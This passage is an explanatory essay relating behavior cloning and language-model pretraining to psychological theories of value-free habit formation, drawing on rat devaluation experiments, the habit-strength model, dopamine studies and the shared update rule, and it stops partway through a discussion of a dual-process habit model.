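# Behavior Cloning and Language-Model Pretraining as Habit Learning Without Values

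## Habits, goals and learning by imitation

In psychology, a habit is a behavior that a familiar situation triggers automatically after enough practice, whether or not the animal or person still wants the result. A goal-directed action, by contrast, is one the animal or person chooses because they expect it to lead to an outcome they currently want. In machine learning, behavior cloning trains a system to copy a demonstrator's recorded actions. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, works in much the same way, by training the model to predict how existing documents continue.

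An old theory in psychology, which has new defenders, holds that repeating an action is enough to form a habit, whatever reward the action brings. Behavior cloning and language-model pretraining also strengthen recorded actions without using rewards. This resemblance may be superficial, or imitation training may literally be the kind of habit learning the theory describes. The answer matters in practice because developers usually train language models with rewards after pretraining. Animal habits often outlast the goals they once served, and habits from pretraining might similarly persist through this later training.

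### The rat and the lever

The standard experiment uses a Skinner box, a chamber with a lever and a food dispenser. A hungry rat presses the lever, a pellet drops, and after some sessions the rat presses steadily. Watching the rat press does not show whether it does so because it expects a pellet and wants one, or simply because being in the box triggers pressing.

Outcome devaluation is the usual way to test whether an action is habitual or goal-directed. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the procedure. After rats have learned to press a lever for food pellets, the experimenter makes the pellets repulsive by pairing them, away from the lever, with injections of lithium chloride, which makes the rats sick. A control group gets the same pellets and injections on separate days, so it keeps its taste for pellets. Both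 groups then return to the lever with the dispenser switched off. The dispenser is off because, if pellets still dropped, a rat could learn by pressing that the lever now brought something nauseating. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

The rat's pressing was goal-directed if it presses less than the controls do, and a habit if it presses just as much even though it would refuse the pellet. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) defines goal-directed action by the same two components, knowledge of what the action causes and the value of that outcome. It also describes a gentler version of the test, in which rats learn two actions that earn different foods, eat their fill of one food, and then choose between the actions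 with no food available. They prefer the action that earned the other food, which a general loss of appetite could not explain.

Longer training tends to turn goal-directed action into habit. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. One group had two days on the final reward schedule and the other had seven. Before each test, the mice drank freely for 45 minutes, either the flavor they had worked for or the other one. The two-day group pressed less after filling up on the flavor they had worked for, while the seven-day group pressed about equally after either flavor.

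Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the number of repetitions. Bouton's laboratory found that rats could form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses when pressing the lever could earn food throughout a long session. When food was available only during a 30-second tone, and many tones passed without it, pressing was still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses. In a further experiment with equal numbers of rewarded presses, rats formed a habit if they could earn food in every tone, but not if they earned it in only half of the tones. Bouton proposes that rats can stop attending to an action when its reward is predictable.

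Contingency degradation breaks the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. In an experiment that Griffiths and colleagues recount, rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. The experimenters then began delivering one of the foods whether or not the rat performed the action that used to earn it, so that the food was equally likely to arrive either way. The rats performed that action less but kept up the other. Devaluation tests whether behavior depends on the outcome's value, while degradation tests whether it depends on the action still causing the outcome. Manusky and colleagues used a related but harsher test, in which a drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds but any press restarted the wait. The mice with more practice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

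In both tests, researchers infer a habit when behavior does not change, so the results are easy to misread. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits when a procedure fails to make the outcome unattractive enough. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report a different problem with the degradation test in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

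### Reward and repetition

The idea that repetition and reward are separate sources of habit goes back to the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who proposed two laws in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). According to the law of effect, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation in which the animal made it, and so more likely to recur there; discomfort weakens the connection. According to the law of exercise, the connection also grows with how often the animal has made the response in that situation, and with how vigorous and prolonged those responses were. Each law holds other things being equal. Thorndike thought that a response that brought neither satisfaction nor discomfort, made often enough, could end up more strongly connected than a satisfying one that the animal rarely made.

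Hearst (1999) stresses in *After the Puzzle Boxes* that, in Thorndike's law of effect, satisfaction was a catalyst that strengthened the bond between situation and response. It was not part of what the animal learned, so no record of the reward remained. The animal came to feel like making that response in that situation, without coming to expect anything from it.

Thorndike later gave up most of the law of exercise. Around 1930 he asked blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing. The law predicts that the lengths they drew most often at the start would become more common, but they did not. People who were told the length of each line improved. He concluded that repetition alone has little effect. The question has since reopened, as the modelling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*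 supports an account in which people learn habits through repetition alone.

### Cached values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn from reward, offers a different reading of habit. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) divide its methods into model-based and model-free. A model-based agent stores a model of which action leads to which result and how much reward each result carries, and it chooses actions by running the model forward. Many model-free agents instead store a cached value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the reward that follows. The agent looks up this value without considering the outcome itself.

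For a single press that leads straight to food, a common rule for updating the cached value comes down to

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \eta\,(r - Q),$$

where r is the reward just received and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Take η = 0.1 and a pellet worth 1. Starting from zero, the cached value of pressing is 0.10 after one press, 0.19 after two and about 0.88 after twenty. Now suppose that the pellet becomes repulsive away from the lever. No press has occurred, so nothing changes the 0.88, and the agent goes back to pressing. The missing pellets during the test do lower the number, but they lower it equally for a control group. A model-based agent behaves differently. It revises its entry for the pellet, its model still leads from pressing to pellets, and pressing loses its appeal at once.

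This is why many researchers equate habit with model-free control and goal-directed action with model-based control. But a direct connection between situation and response would also persist after devaluation, so the test alone cannot distinguish a cached value from a connection that stores no value. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) describe both conceptions and their overlap in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*. In both, past learning guides the response rather than present goals, but they differ on whether a cue retrieves a stored estimate of reward or only the response. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021), in *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, call these the value-based and value-free views, and trace the value-free view to the law of exercise.

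### Training by imitation

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s). Behavior cloning adjusts a policy until it gives high probability to the actions that a demonstrator took. The learner receives pairs of situations and actions and nothing else. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, it observes no reward, and the demonstrator need not be any good at the task. In the usual form, which *LM-GRASP* (2026) applies to scheduling jobs, training minimizes the average negative log-probability of the recorded action:

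$$L(\pi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

If the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.1, that example adds 2.30 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.9 only 0.11. Suppose a driver faced the same view of the road a hundred times and braked seventy times. A policy flexible enough to fit the record reaches its lowest loss by braking with probability 0.7, whether the braking prevented a collision or caused one. The loss is a value-free learning signal, meaning that it depends on which action the demonstrator took and not on how good the outcome was.

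Language models fit the same scheme. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of GPT-4 splitting "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a stretch of text and has to predict the next token. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that this is a special case of behavior cloning. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action appends the token to the text. For an opening x followed by tokens a₁ to a_H, the loss is

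$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid x, a_1, \ldots, a_{h-1}),$$

the same quantity as before. The equivalence is mathematical and leaves no room for dispute. What it implies about habits is another matter, and one difference from Thorndike's account is already visible. The law of exercise concerns responses that the animal itself has made, whereas the recorded actions here are someone else's. Thorndike examined the idea that merely perceiving another's act connects that act to a situation, and wrote that he could find no proof of it.

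Developers often continue training with the same loss on a smaller set of chosen examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Reward fine-tuning is a different kind of training. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes it as a process in which the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. This is close to the law of effect, and it acts on a policy that imitation has already shaped.

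### Three meanings of "value-free"

Calling a way of learning value-free may mean that its learning signal contains no reward, that the trained system stores no representation of value, or that the system's behavior does not depend on the current value of outcomes. The theories above combine these properties in different ways.

| Way of learning | Reward in the learning signal? | Value stored? | Behavior follows present worth? |
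| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law of exercise | No | No | No |
| Law of effect | Yes | No | No |
| Model-free, with cached values | Yes | Yes, for actions | Only after new experience of the action |
| Model-based | Yes | Yes, for outcomes | Yes |
| Behavior cloning | No | Open | Open |

The last row is the contentious one. A system that never receives a reward could still learn something about value, so the lack of reward doesn't justify filling in two more "no" entries. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, comes close to the opposite view when it says that a model trained on an expert's examples copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good. That may often be true, but it does not follow from the loss used in training.

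A hypothetical demonstrator has two levers, the left for sucrose and the right for pellets, and eats its fill of one food before each session. It presses left 20% of the time after eating sucrose and 80% of the time after eating pellets. The training data contain the meals and the presses but no rewards. If the policy's input includes the meal, behavior cloning drives its probability of pressing left to 0.2 after sucrose and 0.8 after pellets, so it usually avoids the food that has just been devalued. If the input omits the meal and there are equal numbers of each kind of session, the policy learns to press left half the time, whatever the demonstrator ate. Only the first policy responds to the foods' current value, though neither ever received a reward.

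Stored value takes one more step. Suppose that the first policy computes from the meal one number for each food, v_s for sucrose and v_p for pellets, and presses left with probability

$$\frac{e^{v_s}}{e^{v_s} + e^{v_p}}.$$

To match the record after a sucrose meal, training has to make v_s lower than v_p by log 4, or about 1.39. If the policy also uses these numbers to choose between other actions that earn the two foods, they function as values, and the policy learned them entirely from watching someone choose. A policy with a two-line table, one line per meal, would fit the same presses equally well without representing the worth of either food. A defender of the habit reading could add that the meal is just another cue, and turning away from sucrose just another response to it. The lever record is consistent with all of these descriptions, but testing the policy with a new action that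 earns sucrose, or a new way of devaluing sucrose, might distinguish them.

Real systems can also fall between the extremes. *EVOKE* (2026) reports a test on 812 pairs of decisions from 134 games that were new to the agent. The decisions in each pair shared the same state, history and available actions but had different goals, and no action made progress towards both. The starting policy got both decisions right in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random choice. In more than half of its errors, it chose an action that suited the other goal. Further training on examples with varied goals more than doubled its accuracy. This result suggests that dependence on context comes partly from what the examples contain, although switching a goal is not quite the same as devaluing an outcome.

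Both sides of the dispute over imitation and habit accept that the loss contains no reward. They disagree about the two open entries in the table. One objection to the habit reading is that a good enough imitator recovers the demonstrator's values from the demonstrator's choices, and so stores values. The other is that a language model takes its goal from the text in its context. If so, its behavior should change when that text includes evidence that an outcome has lost its value. Researchers can test this by devaluing outcomes for language-model agents.

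## The theory that habits form by repetition alone

In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned Thorndike's law of exercise into a computational model. Each time an animal in the model takes an action, its habit of taking that action grows stronger, whatever happens next. The researchers ran the model on a computer and did no new animal experiments, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) reports. The model's first success was therefore to reproduce findings psychologists already had.

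### Habit strength

The model gives every action a in every situation s a habit strength H(s, a), a number between 0 and 1. Each time the animal acts, the habit strength of the action it took moves a little towards 1, and those of the other actions move towards 0:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(A(a) - H(s,a)\bigr),$$

where A(a) is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, use the rule in this form and start every habit strength at 0.5. With α = 0.01, twenty presses in a row take the habit strength of pressing from 0.50 to 0.59, a hundred take it to 0.82, and five hundred take it above 0.99. Growth is fast at first and then slows, which *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*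 compares to the way people's ratings of their own habits change over time.

An animal that presses on 70% of occasions ends up with a habit strength near 0.7, because the upward and downward steps cancel out there. Habit strength is therefore a running average of the animal's past actions and also a forecast of its future ones. The term in brackets is the action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and its predicted probability. The error is large for a surprising action and close to zero for a routine one.

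The rule has the same form as the one for cached values in the previous section, with the action in place of the reward r. The next section shows that the update in behavior cloning has this form too. Under this rule, pressing would strengthen a rat's habit by the same amount whether the rat got a pellet, nothing or a shock. The learning rate α determines how far back the average reaches. At α = 1 only the last choice counts, while at values near 0 the influence of past choices lasts longer, as *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* points out. At α = 0.01, a choice from a hundred trials ago still has 37% of the weight of the latest one.

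### Working beside a goal-directed controller

Repetition cannot tell a rat which lever to press in the first place. The model therefore has a second, goal-directed controller that learns what each action is worth. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, place both model-based and model-free learning on this side of the divide, because both choose by expected reward. A weight w between 0 and 1 then mixes the two controllers. In simplified form, the preference for an action is

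$$D(a) = w\,V(a) + (1-w)\,H(s,a),$$

where V(a) is the current worth of the action.

The habit controller learns from every action, including those that the goal-directed controller chose. A rat that keeps pressing because it wants pellets is also training its habit, and in time the habit controller favors pressing without regard to pellets. In simulations by Miller and colleagues, the weight w also falls as habits grow stronger, and rises again when acting on goals starts to earn reward at a different rate from behavior as a whole.

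To see how this produces a habit in the devaluation test, suppose a rat can either press or do something else. Pressing is better than the alternative by 1 when the rat wants the pellet, and worse by 1 when the pellet is nauseating. The weight w is 0.9 after 20 presses and 0.3 after 500, both invented for this example, and α is still 0.01.

| Training | Pellets | Contribution of goals | Contribution of habit | Preference for pressing |
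| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 presses | Wanted | +0.90 | +0.02 | +0.92 |
| 20 presses | Nauseating | −0.90 | +0.02 | −0.88 |
| 500 presses | Wanted | +0.30 | +0.70 | +1.00 |
| 500 presses | Nauseating | −0.30 | +0.70 | +0.40 |

If the pellets are spoiled after 20 presses, the rat's preference reverses and it stops pressing. After 500 presses, spoiling them only weakens the preference, and the rat keeps pressing. The lithium chloride injections changed V but not H, because the rat wasn't pressing while it was getting sick. Contingency degradation similarly fails to stop the pressing, because H does not encode what pressing causes.

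If habits are cached values, each unrewarded press during the test should weaken the habit. The repetition theory predicts that each press strengthens it, so lack of reward alone can't make the habit fade. For that to happen, the goal-directed controller has to get the rat to do something else often enough to change the average.

The model also explains perseveration, the tendency to repeat recent choices even when they were not rewarded. Each choice strengthens its own habit and weakens the habits for the alternatives, which makes the same choice more likely next time. In one simulation by Miller and colleagues, action A earned a reward half the time and action B never did, and after 1,000 trials the two swapped. The goal-directed controller soon favored B, but the habit controller favored A until long after the swap, when the simulated animal had been choosing B consistently.

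Equal practice does not always produce equal habits, and the model has to rely on the weight, w, to explain why. Animals form habits slowly on variable-ratio schedules, where pressing faster earns proportionally more food, and quickly on variable-interval schedules, where food becomes available after unpredictable delays and pressing faster earns little extra. *Habits without values* lists this difference among the findings that the model accounts for. The number of presses does not explain Bouton's result with tones, where equal numbers of rewarded presses led to a habit in one group of rats but not in the other. A change in w might explain it, but then the pattern of reward would help determine when a habit takes over, even if repetition alone had built it.

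### What the cached-value account predicts

Both accounts predict insensitivity to devaluation, so an experiment has to vary reward and repetition separately to tell them apart. Suppose a rat presses two levers equally often, and the left one always delivers a pellet while the right one does so half the time. The cached values settle near 1 and 0.5, but the habit strengths are equal. Now suppose both levers always deliver a pellet, and the experimenter makes the rat press the left one three times as often as the right one. The cached values are now equal, but the habit strengths settle near 0.75 and 0.25.

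Outside the laboratory, repetition and reward seldom occur separately, because people and animals repeat what has rewarded them. The two accounts still imply different ways to change a habit. The Brown Daily Herald explains that if habits depend on value, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change them. If they depend on repetition, a person who has changed their mind about the outcome still has to practice doing something else. Both accounts could also be partly right. *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, by Pauli and colleagues, illustrates a version in which repetition and reward jointly build habit strength.

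### Action prediction errors in the mouse brain

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is best known for signaling reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for a second kind of dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a deep brain structure that helps select actions.

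Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of tones, mostly low or mostly high. The pitch signaled which of two side ports would deliver water. A fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine release in the tail of the striatum and, for comparison, in the ventral striatum, where dopamine followed reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine rose mainly when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. It barely responded to the water and showed no significant response to the sound.

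An action prediction error, unlike a signal that simply accompanies movement, should shrink as the mouse's choices become predictable, and the dopamine response to the turn did. It was smaller in the last training session than in the first, and changes in the speed and angle of the turns did not account for the decline. The ventral striatum's response to the sound grew over the same period. The response to the turn was also smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. The researchers then replaced one familiar sound with white noise partway through a session. The mice had to make the same turn as before, but nothing they had learned now predicted it, and the dopamine response to the turn increased. White noise alone, played while the mice explored an arena, had no significant effect.

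On a random tenth of trials the port gave three times the usual amount of water, and on another tenth it gave none. Neither change significantly affected dopamine in the tail, although dopamine in the ventral striatum did respond. Tail dopamine also did not change significantly when one port switched to the larger amount partway through a session, which made going there more valuable. The team left out eight mice whose recordings did respond to reward, because it suspected that the optical fibers had missed the tail. Microscopy confirmed this in all six of the mice that the team examined. Without that check, excluding mice because they responded to reward would have biased the data toward the conclusion.

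To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release on one side of the brain during trials where the correct response to the sound was a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice became biased towards that opposite side. They were no more likely to turn that way on the stimulated trials themselves, so the extra dopamine seems to have strengthened the link between sound and turn for later trials instead of driving the movement directly. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect, and neither did stimulating the tail of the striatum when the mouse reached a side port. The mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that they found it neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

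Repetition alone could not teach a mouse the task from scratch. A beginner goes left and right about equally after each sound, so both habit strengths stay near 0.5, and a chance run of choices is as likely to strengthen the wrong turn as the right one. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner with only the value-free controller, it never learned the task. A learner with only reward prediction errors did learn it, and a learner with both signals learned it faster. Reward prediction errors first made the correct turn more common, and action prediction errors then strengthened whichever turn had become common.

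The mice followed the same order. Inactivating cells in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but the effect began to grow consistently once the mice chose correctly on more than 65% of trials. In expert mice, silencing the tail with a drug impaired performance, but silencing the dorsomedial striatum, part of which other researchers have linked to goal-directed action, did not. In the simulation, control passed to the habit controller without an explicit weighting like w. The value-based links from sounds to actions decayed once rewards were no longer surprising, and the value-free links remained.

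The experiments are stronger evidence for a teaching signal that depends on repetition than for the mice having formed a habit. The team did not devalue the water, so nobody knows whether the mice would have kept turning for a drink they no longer wanted. Miller and colleagues had doubted that dopamine has a special role in habits, partly because people with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, learn habits relatively well.

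Greenstreet and colleagues also caution that "value-free" learning can still depend on value indirectly. The mouse repeats turns it first made to get water, so the links in the tail of the striatum come to reflect long-term value even though reward never trained them directly. They suggest that this produces a stable default policy for regular situations, an idea that Moskovitz and colleagues have developed in a dual-process model.

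### Repetition without extra reward in people

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks to separate repetition from value. In one, people learned what different options were worth, while the researchers independently varied how often people chose each one. In the other, people followed instructions to choose some options more often than others and received no reward. People trained under time pressure over four or five days. Options they had chosen more often in training produced stronger habits in the final test. The standard of evidence was lenient, because the researchers had decided beforehand that a positive result on any one measure (choices, response times, ratings or the parameters of fitted models) would count as support.

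The participants also completed two devaluation tasks, a contingency degradation task, and a task that measures model-free learning. Their repetition-based habits had little relation to these measures, and none of the measures was associated with the everyday habits they reported. These results fit poorly with a theory in which a single habit strength produces both the tendency to repeat an action and the insensitivity to devaluation. Nebe and colleagues suspect that the older tasks mostly measure goal-directed control.

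Two other studies inferred the effect of repetition by fitting models to people's choices. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, asked 70 people to steer a character around a five-by-five grid. They had six seconds to make four moves and get as close as possible to a target number of points. The screen highlighted a default route, which earned about the same number of points throughout, while the target varied. The default was among the best routes on 43.75% of the 320 trials. A person could therefore expect the same reward from the default late in the session as early on, even though they had used it far more often by then. The best model multiplied each route's expected reward by a factor that grew with the number of times the person had used it. The strength of this repetition bias varied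 considerably between people.

The task gave participants other reasons to repeat the default. The researchers pointed the default out to them, and in half of the blocks it carried a one-in-four chance of a bonus. Legler and colleagues present the result as evidence of a repetition bias and say they did not set out to test how habits form.

The time limit was much tighter in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, where 60 people had 600 milliseconds to press the key matching a lit position on the screen. In some blocks the positions followed a repeating series of twelve, and in others they were random. Occasionally two positions lit up, and people could choose between one with an 80% chance of earning a point and one with a 20% chance. Compared with random blocks, they chose the better position more often when it came next in the series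 and less often when the worse one came next. Models that counted past key sequences fit these choices better than models that didn't, averaging 43,330 against 44,306 on a measure where lower is better. People who responded faster to the repeating series than to random positions also tended to be more influenced by the series in their choices, with a correlation of 0.65.

However, this comparison does not rule out an explanation based on cached values. The rival models stored one value for each position, but no values for a key given the keys just pressed. Correct presses in the series could also earn points, so a learner that stored the second kind of value might also have come to favor the next key. The study also found that the influence of habit probably isn't fixed. For 30 of the 60 people, the evidence clearly favored a model in which this influence changed when habit conflicted with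 the better choice.

Data from everyday life suggest that repetition and reward both matter, though such data cannot separate their effects as cleanly. Zhang and colleagues put motion sensors on people's toothbrushes and used the record to compute habit strength, which could grow and decay at different rates. The computed strength predicted later brushing better than people's own ratings of their habits did, and in the larger of two studies it also outperformed models based on how often people had brushed before. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) modeled the time between posts for 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined a tendency to keep to recent intervals with learning from Likes, and fit better than models with only one of these.

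### Failures to produce habits by overtraining

The theory's most direct prediction is that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by extending training. According to Nebe and colleagues, only one laboratory study had succeeded with people, and two studies with larger samples could not reproduce its result. Recent findings in animals also conflict.

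Defenders of the theory can reply that the experiments were poorly suited to revealing habits. Training was usually short by everyday standards, and the tests made it obvious which outcome had lost its value, so people could easily work out what to do. There is also evidence that goal-directed control cannot override a habitual response when people have less than about 600 milliseconds to act, and many of the older tests allowed more time. On this account, w stayed high in the experiments. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute because a high w could explain any missing habit. Tight deadlines make the theory easier to test because they directly limit the goal-directed controller's contribution.

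The effect of devaluation also depends on its strength. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue linked to an outcome prompts the action that earns it. Weak devaluation, such as letting subjects eat their fill, did not affect this tendency, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. If a direct link from cue to action were the only influence on behavior, neither should have had an effect. The weighted model is consistent with the result, since the rat in the example above that had pressed 500 times would stop if the pellets became so repulsive that pressing was worse than the alternative by more than about 2.3. But a model with a cached value in place of habit strength would have the same kind of threshold, so this finding doesn't show whether habits store value.

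## The case that imitation training is the same kind of learning

The strongest version of the claim is that behavior cloning and value-free habit formation follow the same learning rule. Both correct a prediction about the next action and stop changing, on average, once the prediction matches how often the action occurs. In both, the prediction then produces behavior. If the claim holds, a pretrained language model would have habits as the theory of value-free habits defines them. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that value-free habits may not require any form of reinforcement learning.

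### The shared update

A language model does not store probabilities directly. For each possible next token it computes a score called a logit, written z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

If the demonstrator took action a*, the loss on that example (the negative log-probability, also called cross-entropy) is

$$-\log \pi(a^* \mid s) = -z_{a^*} + \log \sum_b e^{z_b}.$$

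A small rise in the logit of some action b changes the second term by π(b | s) times the rise. It changes the first term only if b is the action that the demonstrator took. The slope of the loss is therefore π(b | s) − A(b), where A(b) is again 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each logit against its slope by a step that depends on a learning rate η:

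$$z_b \leftarrow z_b + \eta\,\bigl(A(b) - \pi(b \mid s)\bigr).$$

The rule for habit strength was

$$H(s,b) \leftarrow H(s,b) + \alpha\,\bigl(A(b) - H(s,b)\bigr).$$

The bracketed term in both rules is the action prediction error. The update raises the logit of the action taken by 0.1η if the policy had assigned that action a probability of 0.9, and by 0.9η if the probability was 0.1.

The habit rule adjusts the probability itself, while gradient descent adjusts a logit, and a step in the logits changes a probability most near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. With two actions, a small step changes the probability by about 2ηπ(1 − π) times the error, so the softmax learner behaves like a habit learner that slows down as one action's probability approaches 1. This difference comes more from the method of descent than from the loss. Natural gradient descent, a variant that measures steps by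 how far they change the policy's probabilities, cancels the extra factor. For a policy that stores a table of probabilities, it gives the habit rule exactly.

Suppose a demonstrator, always in the same situation, presses the left lever 70% of the time and the right lever 30%. One learner follows the habit rule with α = 0.1, and the other is a softmax policy with η = 0.2. These rates make their steps about equal when the probability of pressing left is 0.5. The table gives that probability before and after one observed press, and the average over the demonstrator's 70/30 mixture.

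| Before | Learner | After a left press | After a right press | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | Habit rule | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.520 |
| 0.50 | Softmax policy | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.520 |
| 0.70 | Habit rule | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.700 |
| 0.70 | Softmax policy | 0.725 | 0.638 | 0.699 |
| 0.90 | Habit rule | 0.910 | 0.810 | 0.880 |
| 0.90 | Softmax policy | 0.904 | 0.863 | 0.891 |

Both learners move up from 0.5 and down from 0.9, with the softmax policy moving more slowly. At 0.7, the errors average to zero for both. The softmax figure is 0.699 because of the size of the steps, but the logits do not change on average. With a constant learning rate, both learners keep fluctuating around 0.7.

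The habit model keeps a separate strength for each situation, whereas a neural network computes its logits from weights that all situations share. Training carries the same error back from the logits to those weights, so an update on one text changes the predictions for others. A rat in a box meets much the same situation hundreds of times, but a language model is seldom trained on the same long passage twice, so the frequency it settles at is an estimate pooled over texts that the network treats as alike. A defender of the view that these are the same kind of learning can fairly reply that no rat meets exactly the same situation twice either, and that any theory of habit must explain which situations count as the same.

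A more awkward point is that the match is with one value-free rule and not with all of them. For their toothbrushing studies, Zhang and colleagues compared four value-free models and chose one with separate rates for growth and decay, because people's reports suggest that habits grow faster than they fade. When the cue is always present, habit strength under that rule settles at

$$\frac{pG}{pG + D},$$

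where p is how often the person performs the action, G is the growth rate and D the decay rate. With G = 0.09 and D = 0.01 (numbers invented for the example), an action performed 70% of the time settles at 0.86 and one performed 30% of the time at 0.73. These are not frequencies and do not add up to 1. The dopamine signal in mice isn't a perfect match either: Greenstreet and colleagues never saw it dip at the time of an action, so it may carry only the positive half of the error.

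Not every imitation algorithm uses the cross-entropy update. Rohatgi and colleagues describe one that learns from the same kind of record by solving a minimax problem, and it performs better when no available policy can match the demonstrator. The claim that imitation training and habit learning are the same therefore applies only to training with the usual cross-entropy loss, which includes pretraining, and it depends on whether a particular model of habit is correct.

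### Changing the rewards and keeping the actions

A thought experiment shows how this kind of training differs from learning by reward. Suppose every reward behind a record of a thousand lever presses were changed, so that presses that earned pellets now earned shocks, but the presses and everything else the learner can observe stayed the same. Training from the same starting weights, on the same examples in the same order, would produce exactly the same policy, because no reward appears in the loss or its gradient.

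The habit rule passes this relabeling test for the same reason, but a cached value fails it. If a pellet counts as 1 and a shock as −1, the stored value of pressing approaches 1 in the world where pressing brings pellets and −1 in the world where it brings shocks. Reward fine-tuning also fails, because the scores determine which outputs become more likely. Nebe and colleagues ran a rough laboratory version of the test by varying how often people chose an option separately from what it was worth, although no experiment can hold everything else about a person fixed.

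The test holds the record fixed, but in real life the record would change. A demonstrator who started getting shocks would soon stop pressing, and a policy trained on the new record would press less. Value can thus affect a cloned policy through the demonstrator's choices, much as it affects a habit through the choices of the goal-directed controller. Language complicates the test because texts often describe outcomes. If the relabeling altered a sentence about a pellet making a rat sick, it would change the tokens the model trains on, and therefore the resulting policy. The model would still only learn to predict that sentence, rather than use it to score its predictions.

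Passing the test is also not enough to make something a habit. A program that learns how often rain follows a red sunset passes it, and can use an update with the same bracketed term, with rain in place of the action. Many kinds of learning correct a prediction in this way, including the learning of cached values, so the form of the equation is little evidence by itself that two kinds of learning are the same. That depends more on what the learner predicts and how the prediction is then used. The rain program only predicts rain, whereas habit strength predicts an action and also makes the animal more likely to take it. A language model only predicts during pretraining, but when it writes, it draws each token from the probabilities it learned.

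### A habit system that learns by imitation

Better evidence that the two are the same kind of learning comes from habit research itself. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated agent whose habit system learns by copying. Kevin Miller, who co-wrote the paper, is also the first author of *Habits without values*.

The agent consists of two neural networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. One produces a control policy π, which selects every action, and the other a default policy π₀, which plays the part of habit. Together they maximize

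$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\bigl[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\bigr],$$

where R is reward, L is a description length and λ sets how much description length matters. L(π₀) measures how complicated the default policy is. In practice, the researchers add noise to the default network's weights and reward it for tolerating more noise, which limits how much information the weights can hold. L(π | π₀) is the extra information needed to describe the controller's behavior to someone who already knows the default, and the agent computes it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies. When the controller is certain of an action, this cost equals the cloning loss on that action.

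Reward trains only the controller. The default network learns from the two description-length terms, and the second of these makes it imitate. As Moskovitz and colleagues note, reducing the divergence amounts to maximum likelihood estimation with the controller as the source of the data. This is behavior cloning, with the controller as demonstrator. In most of the simulations the default network even trains on a stored record of the controller's past experience. Its logits move by

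$$\eta\,\bigl(\pi(b \mid s) - \pi_0(b \mid s)\bigr),$$

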